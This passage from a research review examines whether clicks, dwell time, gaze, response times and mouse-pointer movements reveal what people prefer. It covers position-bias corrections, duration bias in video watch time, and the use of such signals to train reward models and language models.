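Most of this reasoning is easy to confirm in a simulation, where the researcher decides how the simulated people click. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing real search logs along with separate relevance ratings by experts. In 2024, Hager and colleagues used this data to test whether corrected models agree with the experts better than uncorrected ones. They found no consistent improvement from standard propensity corrections, according to *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026).

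The scores measure how highly the experts rated each model's top ten results, with more weight on those nearest the top. One training method, LambdaRank, scored 8.23 without correction and 8.22 with a correction called pairwise debiasing. Changing the model or the training method changed the score far more, with uncorrected versions ranging from 7.55 to 8.48. BM25, an old formula that compares the words in a query with those in a document, scored 9.54, higher than any of the models trained on clicks.

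Baidu's users may still have been affected by position bias. The experts rated how well a document matched a query, which may not be what users wanted, so a correction could bring a model closer to users' preferences without improving its score on the experts' ratings. Without an independent measure of what people want, it is hard for anyone inferring goals to tell a failed correction from a successful one. The corrections may also have used poor estimates of how likely users were to examine each result, which are difficult to get from an ordinary log.

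### Can examination and relevance be separated?

The most direct way to estimate how often people examine each rank is to show the same item at different ranks. If the better result in the example gets a click rate of 0.45 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 5, people must examine rank 1 three times as often as rank 5. This gives only the ratio between the two examination rates, but that is enough to put items in the right order.

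Now suppose that the result always appears at rank 5. Its click rate of 0.15 fits an examination of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.5, but it fits 0.8 and about 0.19 equally well. More searches would make the estimate of the click rate more precise, but no number of them would show which pair is correct. Statisticians call examination and relevance "not identifiable" from this kind of data.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows when relevance can be recovered from clicks. The test uses a graph with a dot for each position on the page and a line between two dots if the same result has appeared in both positions for the same query. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the data can separate examination from relevance, up to one unknown scale factor. If the dots fall into separate groups, each group has its own unknown scale factor, so results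 shown in different groups of positions can't be compared.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, extended this to two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One neural network, or tower, scores the item, and the other scores its place. The model adds the scores and converts the sum to a click probability:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(place score + item score)))

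If certain items appear only at rank 5, adding 1 to the score for that rank and subtracting 1 from those items' scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Moving items to other ranks can resolve this ambiguity, and Hager and colleagues proved that it is also enough for similar items to appear at different ranks, provided that the model gives similar items similar scores. For example, one photo of a tiled kitchen could appear at the top of a feed and another near the bottom. But the more details a model uses to describe items, the fewer of them count as similar, and deep neural networks can give very different scores to very similar items. Ma cites both this work and Fris and Hager (2026) for the conclusion that a flexible model may identify neither relevance nor examination unless items move between ranks or resemble items shown at other ranks.

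As a company's ranking improves, two-tower models trained on the resulting clicks tend to get worse. Zhang and Bendersky (2023), in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, attribute this to the link between position and relevance. A good ranker puts relevant items at the top, so the tower that should learn only the effect of position also learns about relevance. Hager and colleagues disagree. They proved that the old ranking does no harm if the two-tower model can represent people's real behaviour and its scores are identifiable. They attribute the harm to the model's errors, which distort the results when they are related to where the old ranking put each item.

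They tested this with a million simulated searches based on Bing data. A model with a separate score for every pair of query and result could not recover the effect of position from a fixed ranking, but it could once some searches used a random order. Models that described items by their features could recover the effect even from a fixed ranking, as long as the simulated users' behavior matched the models' assumptions. When the researchers hid 36 of the 136 features that the old ranker had used, the estimates became biased, and the bias grew as the order became less random. Giving more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared reduced this bias, but only if the order varied at least a little.

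Feeds are probably closer to the case with hidden features. A recommender may use a person's whole history to choose and arrange items. If a later model lacks some of that history, its estimate of the effect of position can partly reflect the information the recommender used to arrange the items.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes a way to use logs in which the ranking never varies. Even with a fixed order, people only sometimes look at lower items. To estimate how well a new ranking would do, the method weights each click by how much more likely it would be under that ranking. A wrong model of which items people look at would make those click probabilities wrong, though.

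### Stopping as a decision

Click models usually treat position bias as a distortion to remove. Ma argues that reading from the top and stopping early can be perfectly rational, because rank is itself information about quality. In Ma's model, a person pays a small cost to inspect each item, and each inspection also tells her something about the rest of the page. When she stops, she keeps the best item she has found or falls back on an alternative elsewhere. After t items, she should stop if

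M − m ≥ α + κ

M is the value of her best option so far, including the alternative, and m is her current estimate of the page's average quality. α is how much better or worse than average she expects the item in the next position to be, and κ is a margin that reflects the effort of looking and how much she might gain from it. She stops once her best option is far enough above what she expects from the page.

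Someone may stop after the first item because it satisfied her, because it disappointed her so much that she gave up on the page, or because she trusted the ranking so much that she would have stopped there whatever the item was like.

The mix of satisfied and disappointed people among those who stop depends on how good their alternative is. In one of Ma's illustrations, the first item's value averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the alternative is worth −0.5. Under a simplified rule that looks one step ahead, a person with these numbers stops if the first item is worth more than about 1.8 or less than about −2.8. About 15% of people stop there, and nine in ten of them are satisfied. If the alternative is worth 1, 60% stop at the first item, and about three-quarters of them are disappointed. The log looks the same for both groups. A purchase or booking would help to tell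 them apart, but the woman with the feed isn't buying anything.

In this example, a person keeps browsing after a mediocre item. She stops after an excellent one because she is unlikely to find a better one, and after a terrible one because it lowers her opinion of the page. In the cascade model and the dynamic Bayesian network, a better item can only make stopping more likely. Ma derives this difference from theory and suggests ways to test it, but hasn't observed it in people. It may be weaker in a mixed feed, where a person can infer little about the next photograph from one dull celebrity story.

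The model also predicts that a more accurate ranking leads to less data on whether it is right. As the ranking improves, the first item is more likely to be the best, so people have less reason to look at the rest. Ma proves that if looking takes any effort at all, then beyond some level of accuracy everyone stops at the first item. An item lower down could still be better, but the log would contain no evidence of it. In one of Ma's simulations, the ranking was fairly poor and people inspected 6.3 of 10 items on average, but they still missed the item with the highest expected relevance in 26% of searches. Occasionally moving items at random would help here too, but some people would see a worse list.

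Ma then trained a ranking model on 1.4 million Baidu searches, using how far down the page each person got and ignoring clicks. It scored 9.10 on the experts' ratings. A model trained on clicks from the same searches, with the same 781 features, scored 7.60. The depth model also beat the best click-trained model from the 2024 study, which scored 8.48.

This is good evidence that stopping points contain information that clicks miss, but weaker evidence for Ma's account of why people stop. The click model in the matched comparison crudely assumed that every unclicked result was irrelevant, so part of the gain may come from dropping that assumption. Ma counted a result as inspected if it appeared on the screen at all, whether or not the person looked at it. BM25 still did better than the depth model, at 9.54, even though the depth model's features included nine measures of word matching.

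### Grids, carousels and single-item feeds

Joachims and colleagues tracked students who had questions to answer and a single column of text links to read. People browsing freely are more likely to see a grid of thumbnails, carousels (rows that slide sideways), or a feed that fills the screen with one item at a time. Like the classic click models, Ma's model leaves out carousels and side panels.

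The cascade model is hard to apply to a grid, because it assumes that a person who clicked on an item had already rejected everything before it, and a grid has no obvious reading order. In a carousel, some items stay hidden until the person swipes, so examination depends on an action that may itself show interest. The effect of position may also vary, since attention in the newsfeed eye-tracking experiment depended on what else was on the screen. A propensity measured on one arrangement could therefore be wrong for another, and a curve measured on search results would be a poor guide to grids or carousels. The even attention below the scroll line in Google's results suggests that a developer should at least record what was visible on the screen as well as each item's rank.

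In a feed that shows one item at a time, there is much less doubt about which item the person saw. But the recommender still determines which items each person gets, and only people who keep scrolling reach the later ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) warns that an item's click or watch rate in such logs mixes its appeal with its exposure, its creator's audience and the period when it circulated. The study reduces this problem by using KuaiRand, a set of video logs that includes randomly inserted videos, and comparing pairs of these videos that are similar in length and were shown to the same person on the same day. However, the person's viewing history still comes from the ordinary feed, so a model that uses it may partly learn what the recommender selected.

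## Does a long look mean that someone likes what they see?

Usenet readers in the 1990s spent longer on the messages they rated highly, and search companies hoped dwell time would work as well on web pages. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, used a browser plug-in to record what people did while searching and ask how satisfied they were. Behaviour correlated strongly with satisfaction, and the researchers used clicks, dwell time and how a session ended to predict people's ratings. Their study is also the source of the popular rule of thumb that a click counts as satisfied if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds.

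An earlier study of everyday browsing gave a less encouraging result. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, gave seven PhD students laptops that logged their activity for fourteen weeks. Every week the students sorted pages they had visited by task, such as shopping or writing a dissertation, and rated how useful each page had been, for a total of 4,845 pages. Display time was related to usefulness for only one student, but it differed significantly between tasks for five. One student, for example, kept pages open longer when reading news than when shopping. Some students also kept pages open longer than others did, regardless of how useful they found them.

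With seven people, this study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The students also rated most pages as fairly useful, so there were few useless ones to compare them with. But the study is closer to ordinary browsing than the Usenet trials were.

Kelly and Belkin also measured the length of many visits in two ways, with software on the laptop and with a server that the pages passed through. Across 2,776 visits with both measurements, the correlation was 0.013, or practically zero. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (*Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*, 2014) point out that estimates of dwell time depend on what a log records. Two companies' figures for "time on page" may therefore measure different things.

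If display time depends on the task, the cutoff for counting a visit as long should too. White and Kelly (2006) compared four algorithms that estimated relevance from display time, with cutoffs tailored to the task or the person. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that tailoring the cutoff to the task improved the results.

### How long is long enough?

The 30-second rule fails on pages that are unusually hard or easy. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples from a search engine's logs. In one, someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that judges considered unsatisfactory. In the other, someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parmesan spent 19 seconds on an easy page that met the need.

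To find better cutoffs, Kim and colleagues labelled 104,000 clicks, counting a click as dissatisfied if the person then reworded the query. They fitted separate curves to the dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks for each kind of page. Satisfaction became more likely than dissatisfaction at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and over 200 for difficult ones.

These cutoffs are far above 30 seconds, partly because the sample was designed so that half of its clicks were dissatisfied. In a more natural sample, judges rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied, or odds of 4.8 to 1. A dwell time twice as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones would lower those odds only to 2.4 to 1, a 71% chance that the person was satisfied. The cutoffs may also be high because Kim and colleagues measured dwell time as the time until the next click or query. A person who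 found the answer and then left the computer for an hour would appear to have spent that hour reading the page.

They then tested how well various kinds of information predicted the judges' ratings of 3,204 other clicks, half of them satisfied.

| Information used | Clicks classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, plus estimated dwell-time curves for that kind of page | 70.0% |
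| Facts about the query and page, such as topic and reading level | 73.7% |
| Facts about the query and page, plus dwell time | 74.2% |
| All of the above | 80.7% |

Dwell time alone did little better than guessing, which would get 50%. Adding it to the facts about the query and page made no significant difference. Comparing it with the times that satisfied and dissatisfied visitors typically spend on similar pages did improve the predictions. That improvement may overstate the value of dwell time, because some of the added measurements described only those typical times and would have been the same however long the person stayed.

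The judges were also guessing how satisfied someone else was. Kim and colleagues cite Kelly and Belkin's study as showing a correlation between reading time and relevance, although it found no general relationship.

### Long videos collect more watch time

Video platforms have a similar problem, because a video's length limits how long someone can watch it without replaying it. Researchers call this duration bias. In 2016 Covington and colleagues described a YouTube model that weighted each watched video by its watch time. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) criticises this approach for assuming that interest grows in proportion to time.

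Dividing watch time by the video's length creates the opposite bias, since short clips are easier to finish. In 2022 Zhan and colleagues proposed D2Q, a method that compares each video only with others of similar length and predicts where a viewing's watch time would rank among them. This table shows the difference for three clips, with invented numbers.

| Length of clip | Time watched | Share watched | Share of viewings of similar-length clips that were shorter |
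|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 180 seconds | 45 seconds | 25% | 60% |

Each of the three measures ranks a different clip first. The last column seems fairest, but it would also hide a real preference for long videos. If a person enjoys documentaries more than ten-second jokes, comparing documentaries only with other documentaries removes that preference along with the bias.

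Several later methods try to correct watch time for more than the video's length. One compares watch time with what is normal for both the person and the video. Another treats the end of a video as an interruption and estimates how long the person would have kept watching if it had continued. A third tries to subtract the time people spend working out that a video doesn't interest them.

Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe a more ambitious correction that Google tested on YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos. Their model predicts each reaction, such as finishing a video or pressing "like", by adding two scores:

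prediction score = baseline + advantage

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the person's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The advantage depends on the match between the person and the video. Chang and colleagues train the baseline separately, so the advantage can include only what the baseline doesn't explain. The advantage comes from three hidden numbers, which represent how much the person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative.

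The corrected consumption score stayed roughly flat as videos got longer, as intended. It was also about the same for videos people liked and videos they disliked. The two groups differed most on the score for positive or negative response, which the model learned partly from surveys and negative feedback. This is evidence that watching, even corrected for length, is a weak sign of whether someone is pleased or annoyed. But the comparison covers only videos that drew an explicit reaction, and most people scroll on without giving one.

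In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% over the existing system. Chang and colleagues don't say how YouTube calculates this measure, so it is hard to know how closely it matches what viewers would say they wanted. In offline tests, the new model was much better at predicting likes but slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues think this is because the old system relied on people finishing short videos more often.

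### Why looking and liking go together

Laboratory studies of choice give a better reason to expect a link between looking and liking. When people choose between two pictures, they look more and more at the one they are about to pick. Psychologists call this the gaze cascade.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, looked for the effect in the kind of comparison that developers use to train image generators. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, along with the prompt that had produced each pair. They took as long as they liked to choose between the images, 11 seconds on average. They divided their gaze evenly between the two until about a second before they answered. When they chose, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

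A statistical model using all the gaze measurements predicted the choice correctly in 75% of trials, but the last place a person looked was enough to predict it in 76%. The last look may reflect little more than a decision the person had already made. Without the last look, the model's accuracy fell to 68% (95% confidence interval 61% to 74%). People spent 2.30 seconds looking at the image they chose and 2.13 seconds looking at the other, a difference that was consistent across people but very small.

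Long looks and liking are linked in this setting, but mostly at the end of a choice between two items. Someone scrolling through a feed often makes no such choice. The image study also required an eye tracker, whereas an ordinary log records only how long an item was on the screen.

Looking can also influence what people choose. In a 2003 study, Shimojo and colleagues showed two faces in alternation, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, so that people had to keep moving their eyes between them. After several repetitions, people preferred the face shown for longer in about 59% of trials. The effect disappeared when people saw the faces for the same unequal times without moving their eyes. Armel and colleagues later found that showing a food for longer made people more likely to choose it if it was appealing, but less likely if it was unappealing.

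The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010, explains both results. In this model, a person choosing between A and B gathers noisy evidence until it favours one of them strongly enough. The item she isn't looking at counts for less. On average, the evidence moves towards A at a rate proportional to

- r(A) − θ · r(B) while she looks at A
- θ · r(A) − r(B) while she looks at B.

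Here r is what an item is worth to her, and θ is the weight given to the value of the item she isn't looking at. Krajbich and colleagues estimated θ at about 0.3 for people choosing snacks.

Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 12. The evidence moves towards A at a rate of 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 while she looks at A, and towards B at a rate of 12 − 3 = 9 while she looks at B. If she looks at A more than 58% of the time, the evidence will on average favour A, even though B is worth more to her. If both items are worth −10, the evidence moves away from A at a rate of 7 while she looks at A, which fits the result for unappealing foods.

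In the original model, the direction of a person's gaze doesn't depend on which item is better. Looking longer at an item then helps to predict that she will choose it, even though she didn't look longer because she liked it. This makes it harder to infer goals from a feed, because the feed's designers control much of what draws the eye. A larger thumbnail could attract a longer look and also make people more likely to choose the item. The look and the choice would then both seem to show a preference that the layout had partly created.

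### Gaze in reward models

Researchers have also tried adding data on reading behaviour to reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) introduced GazeReward, a method that gives the reward model the text of an answer along with measurements such as the total time readers spend on each word. The best version raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

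However, the reading times for these answers were predicted from the words alone, by models trained on recordings of people reading other texts. No one's eyes were tracked as they read the answers themselves, so two people with opposite opinions of an answer would be assigned identical gaze measurements. The predictions may help a reward model detect features of the text, such as difficult words, but they contain no information about how any particular person reacted.

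The baselines were also weak. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models where guessing would get about 50%, the version based on Mistral 7B scored 41.2% without gaze measurements and up to 60.5% with them. GazeReward is a promising result for using reading models as extra inputs, but it didn't test whether a long look means that someone likes an answer.

### When a slow choice means indifference

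People choose quickly between two things when they strongly prefer one, and slowly when they find them about equally good. A long decision therefore usually means a weak preference, whereas all the studies so far treated a longer look as a sign of liking.

The standard drift-diffusion model, which ignores where people look, makes this precise. Let d be the preference gap, meaning the reward of the first item minus the reward of the second. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts at an average rate of d, with random noise. The person chooses the first item when the evidence reaches +1/2 and the second when it reaches −1/2. The mean decision time is

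tanh(d/2) / (2d)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is close to its argument near zero. When d is close to 0, the mean time is close to 0.25, in the model's arbitrary units. The probability of choosing the first item is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1.

| Preference gap d | Chance of choosing the better item | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
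| Near 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Choices distinguish small gaps well but large ones poorly. A person with a gap of 4 and a person with a gap of 8 both pick the better item almost every time, but the second person takes about half as long.

Combining choices with times recovers the gap. Count a choice of the first item as +1 and of the second as −1. The evidence always ends at +1/2 or −1/2, so its average final position is half the average choice. Since drift is distance divided by time,

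d = average choice / (2 × average time)

For example, if someone chooses the first item in 88% of repeated comparisons, the average choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. With an average time of 0.19, d is 0.76 / 0.38 = 2.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this formula to help a model adapt to people unlike those in its training data. The model sees some of a new person's choices and has to predict the next one without retraining. Sun and colleagues proved that a simple one-layer transformer can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Average choices follow the curved tanh function, and this transformer can only apply one fixed linear rule to them. Dividing them by average time removes the curve, and the researchers proved that the model's error then shrinks towards zero as the numbers of examples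 and people grow.

A more flexible method could still recover the gap from enough repeated choices alone, because in the drift-diffusion model each probability of choosing the first item corresponds to exactly one value of d. Response times are useful mainly because real data are limited, especially when someone almost always picks the same item.

The proof also relies on averaging choices and times across many people with the same preferences, then dividing the average choice by the average time. A browsing log usually records one person making each choice once. Dividing a single choice by its own time would overstate the gap on average, because a few very fast decisions would produce enormous values.

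The method still helped in a small test on real choices. Forty-two people chose between pairs of snack lotteries, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four examples, accuracy rose less, from 58.1% to 60.5%.

People also differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. Suppose a cautious person waits until the evidence reaches +1 or −1. With a strong preference of d = 4, her mean decision time is 0.25, the same as that of a hastier person with no preference at all. The formula would give her gap as 2. It would still rank her own preferences correctly, but would make them look weaker than a less careful person's.

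The AI-image study gives only modest support for using time as a sign of indifference. Response time alone correctly predicted whether people were highly confident in their choice in 58% of trials, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. The number of times they looked back and forth between the images was a better predictor, at 66%. People also switched more often per second when they were unsure, so longer trials don't fully explain the result. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using these switches to find less reliable preference labels.

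### Deciding and enjoying

These two interpretations of viewing time conflict only if a system treats deciding and enjoying as the same activity. The woman with the feed kept the first kitchen photo on her screen for 9 seconds and didn't click. If she was deciding whether to open it, the delay suggests that opening it and scrolling on seemed about equally good to her, whereas a pause to enjoy the photo in the feed suggests that she liked it.

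Her 15 seconds on the second photo came after a click, so they are easier to treat as viewing time. A log that separates time before a click from time after it helps a developer choose an observation model. This doesn't work for autoplay videos, because people watch them while deciding whether to keep watching.

### What else makes a look long?

A log can also show a long look because the item is long or difficult, the person is confused, or nobody is at the screen. Some of these causes are easier than others to distinguish from interest using a log.

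| Cause | Evidence a log could contain | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Long item | Word count or video length | Whether the person prefers long items |
| Difficult item | Estimated reading level and topic | How difficult this person finds it |
| Confusion | A reworded query soon afterwards | Whether the person was confused or had a new question |
| Absence | A long gap with no scrolling, typing or pointer movement | Whether the person left or was reading quietly |

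A person may look at a page for a long time because it is long, difficult or confusing. Length is the easiest to account for because a system can measure it without observing the person. Difficulty is harder because it depends on the reader, and a page about pensions may be slow work for one person and routine for another. Confused people using a search engine may try another query, which gives the system some evidence of their confusion. In a feed, they may just scroll on, as satisfied people would.

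Even a few people who leave a page open while away from it can badly distort the average viewing time. Suppose that 95 people read a page for 40 seconds each and five others leave it open for ten minutes while they do something else. The average visit is 68 seconds, although nobody read for that long. The median, or middle value, would largely solve this problem for a page with many visitors, but it doesn't help with one person's single visit.

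Recording whether the page is in the active window helps too, but only when people switch to another window, because the page stays active if they walk away from the laptop. Scrolling is better evidence of presence. The woman scrolled to the end of the divorce article, so she was probably there for at least part of the 70 seconds.

Even if we knew exactly when a person was present, we wouldn't know why she stayed. Chang and colleagues note that a long watch on YouTube can come from enjoyment or from passive consumption. People also linger on things that upset them. Length, reading level and scrolling would be the same in each case.

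## Does the mouse pointer show what someone prefers?

A browser can easily record the position of the mouse pointer several times a second, whereas recording gaze takes an eye tracker or a webcam. Developers therefore hope to use the pointer to estimate where someone is looking. The woman with the feed rested her pointer on the first kitchen photo for 4 of the 9 seconds it was on her screen. A system that treats this as a sign that she liked the photo has to assume that she was looking where she pointed, and that she looked because she liked what she saw. The second assumption has the same problems as dwell time, but researchers can test the first directly.

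### How closely does the pointer follow the eyes?

Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, tracked the eyes and pointers of 38 people as each did 32 search tasks on Bing. On search results pages, the pointer was on average 178 pixels from where the person was looking, or nearly 5 cm on the study's monitor. On the pages people opened from the results, the average was 215 pixels.

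In *User See, User Point*, Huang, White and Buscher (2012) used recordings of 36 of these people to find out when the pointer is a good guide to where someone is looking.

| What the pointer was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Resting for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Moving while the person examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
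| Moving in the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
| Clicking | – | 74 pixels |

The pointer was closest to where people were looking when they were about to click, which is when its position adds least to a log. It was furthest away when it was resting. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that a long rest in one place, unlike a long gaze, probably means the person's attention is somewhere else. The woman's 4 seconds on the kitchen photo were a rest of this kind. However, an error of 233 pixels matters less for a large photo than for search results, where it can span several items.

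Pointer use also varied more between people than between tasks. Some people kept the pointer within about 130 pixels of their gaze on average, while others averaged about 280. One person left it idle 29% of the time and another 79%. A rule fitted to one person may therefore not work for another.

The pointer typically reached a spot about 0.7 seconds after the eyes did, and it lagged for every person in the study. The lag is less consistent outside the laboratory. In Liebling and Dumais's study of everyday computer use, gaze led the pointer only about two-thirds of the time, according to *Attention and Information Acquisition*. People who know roughly where a button is can start moving the pointer towards it before they look.

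A system can partly correct for the gap between pointer and gaze. Huang and colleagues predicted gaze from the pointer's position, how long it had been still, how long the page had been open and where the pointer went next. This reduced the typical error from 237 to 181 pixels for people who were not in the training data.

### What hovering adds to clicks

For the 2011 study, Huang and colleagues also recorded pointer movements in 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees. They compared hovers and clicks with trained judges' ratings of 1,290 search results. Among searches with clicks, how often people hovered over a result correlated with its rating at 0.46, slightly better than the 0.42 for how often they clicked on it. The advantage was larger for results with fewer than five recorded showings, at 0.45 against 0.35, which suggests that hovering is most useful where clicks are scarce.

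Longer hovers went with slightly lower ratings, though. In the same searches, the longest time anyone hovered over a result had a correlation of −0.15 with its rating, and hovering without clicking had a correlation of −0.26. The meaning of a hover also depended on the result's rank. When people hovered over the first result and moved away, they were less likely to click on it later, but for results further down they were more likely to. This is probably because people usually click on a good first result straight away, so moving off it suggests doubt. Many people never reach the eighth result, so a hover there at least shows that someone considered it.

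Hovering may therefore be better evidence that someone saw an item than that they liked it. Huang, White and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Searcher Models Using Mouse Cursor Activity*, used it this way in a click model, the dynamic Bayesian network, with data from 1.8 million Bing searches. They added two rules:

- If someone hovers over a result, the model assumes that they examined it and every result above it.
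- If someone scrolls, the model assumes that they examined the results that came into view.

They then tested how well the model predicted other people's clicks, using a measure called perplexity. A perfect model scores 1, and one that gives every result a 50% chance of a click scores 2. Scrolling data improved predictions for ranks 2 to 5 but made them slightly worse for ranks 6 to 10. Adding hovers improved the score further, from 1.46 to 1.37 at rank 2 and from 1.25 to 1.21 at rank 3, with little effect elsewhere. Hovers added little because people had mostly scrolled to the results they hovered over. The model may have performed poorly at lower ranks because it had too little data, since people scrolled in only 30% of searches.

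### Pointer and gaze on AI answers

People rarely click on anything in an AI model's answer, so pointer movements could be more valuable there. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* introduces IFLLM, a dataset that Chang and colleagues collected to test this. They recruited 59 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked AI models questions, completing 1,336 tasks. In 695 of these, they saw two models' answers side by side and stated which they preferred. In the other 641, they saw one answer at a time and compared it with the previous one.

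About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the pointer and an estimate of gaze from the worker's webcam. It also recorded which character of the answer was at each position. The researchers turned these traces into features such as

- the furthest character the worker reached in each answer
- the time spent on each answer, in seconds and as a share of the total
- the average position in the text, overall and in each of 20 equal periods
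- the difference between the times spent on the left and right answers.

They gave these features, along with the lengths of the question and answers, to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. This table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer in the side-by-side tasks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method and information | Accuracy |
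|---|---|
| Language model, text only | 55.5% |
| Language model, text plus selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, 50 selected features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without the pointer | 60.9% |

The answers were hard to judge from their text because they all came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to pick the better answer, agreed with the workers only 53% of the time. Against that baseline, reading behaviour clearly helped predict which answer workers preferred. They tended to prefer the one they had spent more time on and read further into.

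The rise from 55% to 64% probably overstates the benefit. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the forest on. This tends to inflate accuracy, so performance on new data may be closer to the 60.7% that the forest achieved with every feature. Removing the pointer data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data, but the difference was under two percentage points. Webcams also estimate gaze only roughly, so a proper eye tracker might have reversed the order.

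The results were much worse when workers scored a single answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two. The features explained only about 5% of the variation in those scores. The researchers suggest this is because workers used the scale differently from one another and rarely changed their score within a session. An item in a feed is more like a single answer than one of a pair, because nobody asks the person to compare it with the item next to it.

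### Why the pointer helped

Pointer and gaze were strongly correlated on medium and long answers, because workers had to move the pointer into each answer's text box to scroll. They were only weakly correlated on short answers, so the random forest relied much more on gaze there.

The pointer signal therefore depends on the layout as well as the reader. With two scrolling boxes side by side, the pointer's position shows which answer someone is reading. In an ordinary feed, the whole page scrolls wherever the pointer is, so the pointer could stay in the margin the whole time. The log would still show how far the woman had scrolled, but the pointer would add little.

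Layout also affected how people read. Workers moved through the left answer faster than the right one. On the right, they concentrated on the opening words, while on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. A system that judged preference only by time spent would favour answers on the right. Switching the sides at random would stop this bias from favouring one model, but each comparison would still be distorted.

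Individual readers varied even more. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. For the last group, stopping early can't be strong evidence of dislike, since they stop early on most things.

### Training models on the predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3 4B. They first trained each model to imitate the collected answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. The language model GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers to 300 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how much DPO raised the average score. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

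| Source of the preferences | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |
| Language model, text only | 0.12 |
| Random forest without the pointer | 0.11 |
| Random forest with pointer and gaze | 0.19 |
| Random forest without gaze | 0.35 |

The forest without gaze produced nearly three times the gain of the text-only model, and its advantage over imitation alone was larger for longer answers. But it also did better than the forest with both signals, which had predicted the workers' preferences more accurately, and much better than the workers' stated preferences, which it had learned to predict.

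Chang and colleagues think stated preferences did poorly because they lacked information about confidence. The forest's predictions came with a confidence level, so training could give more weight to the clear cases. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 mini's preferences differed from the workers'. In that case, a gain of 0.35 would show that the models had moved towards GPT-4.1 mini's preferences, not necessarily the workers'.

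A small human check partly addresses this. Crowd workers judged answers to 30 questions from one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B. They preferred the version trained on pointer and gaze to the version without DPO in 50% of judgments, and the reverse in 37%. They preferred the version trained on text-only predictions to the version without DPO in only 29%, and the reverse in 48%. These results support using reading behaviour, but the check didn't test the pointer-only method that produced the gain of 0.35. GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of Llama also differed from the workers'. On all 300 questions, they showed a larger gain for the text-only version (0.54) than for the version trained on pointer and gaze (0.38).

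### Does this carry over to free exploration?

The workers in IFLLM had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and state a preference before moving on, so they were not browsing freely. People who know they will have to choose between two answers have a reason to read both. Some of the features also covered the time when workers were marking their preferences, so part of the signal may come from the marking itself. 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the random forest was probably tested largely on people whose habits it had already learned.

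In *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration*, Milisavljevic, Abate and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to look at 18 ordinary web pages, half of them freely and half in search of particular images or icons, and analysed the first 20 seconds of each visit. People moved the pointer 18.9% of the time when viewing freely and 23.3% of the time when searching. They scrolled 10.9% of the time when viewing freely and 23.8% of the time when searching.

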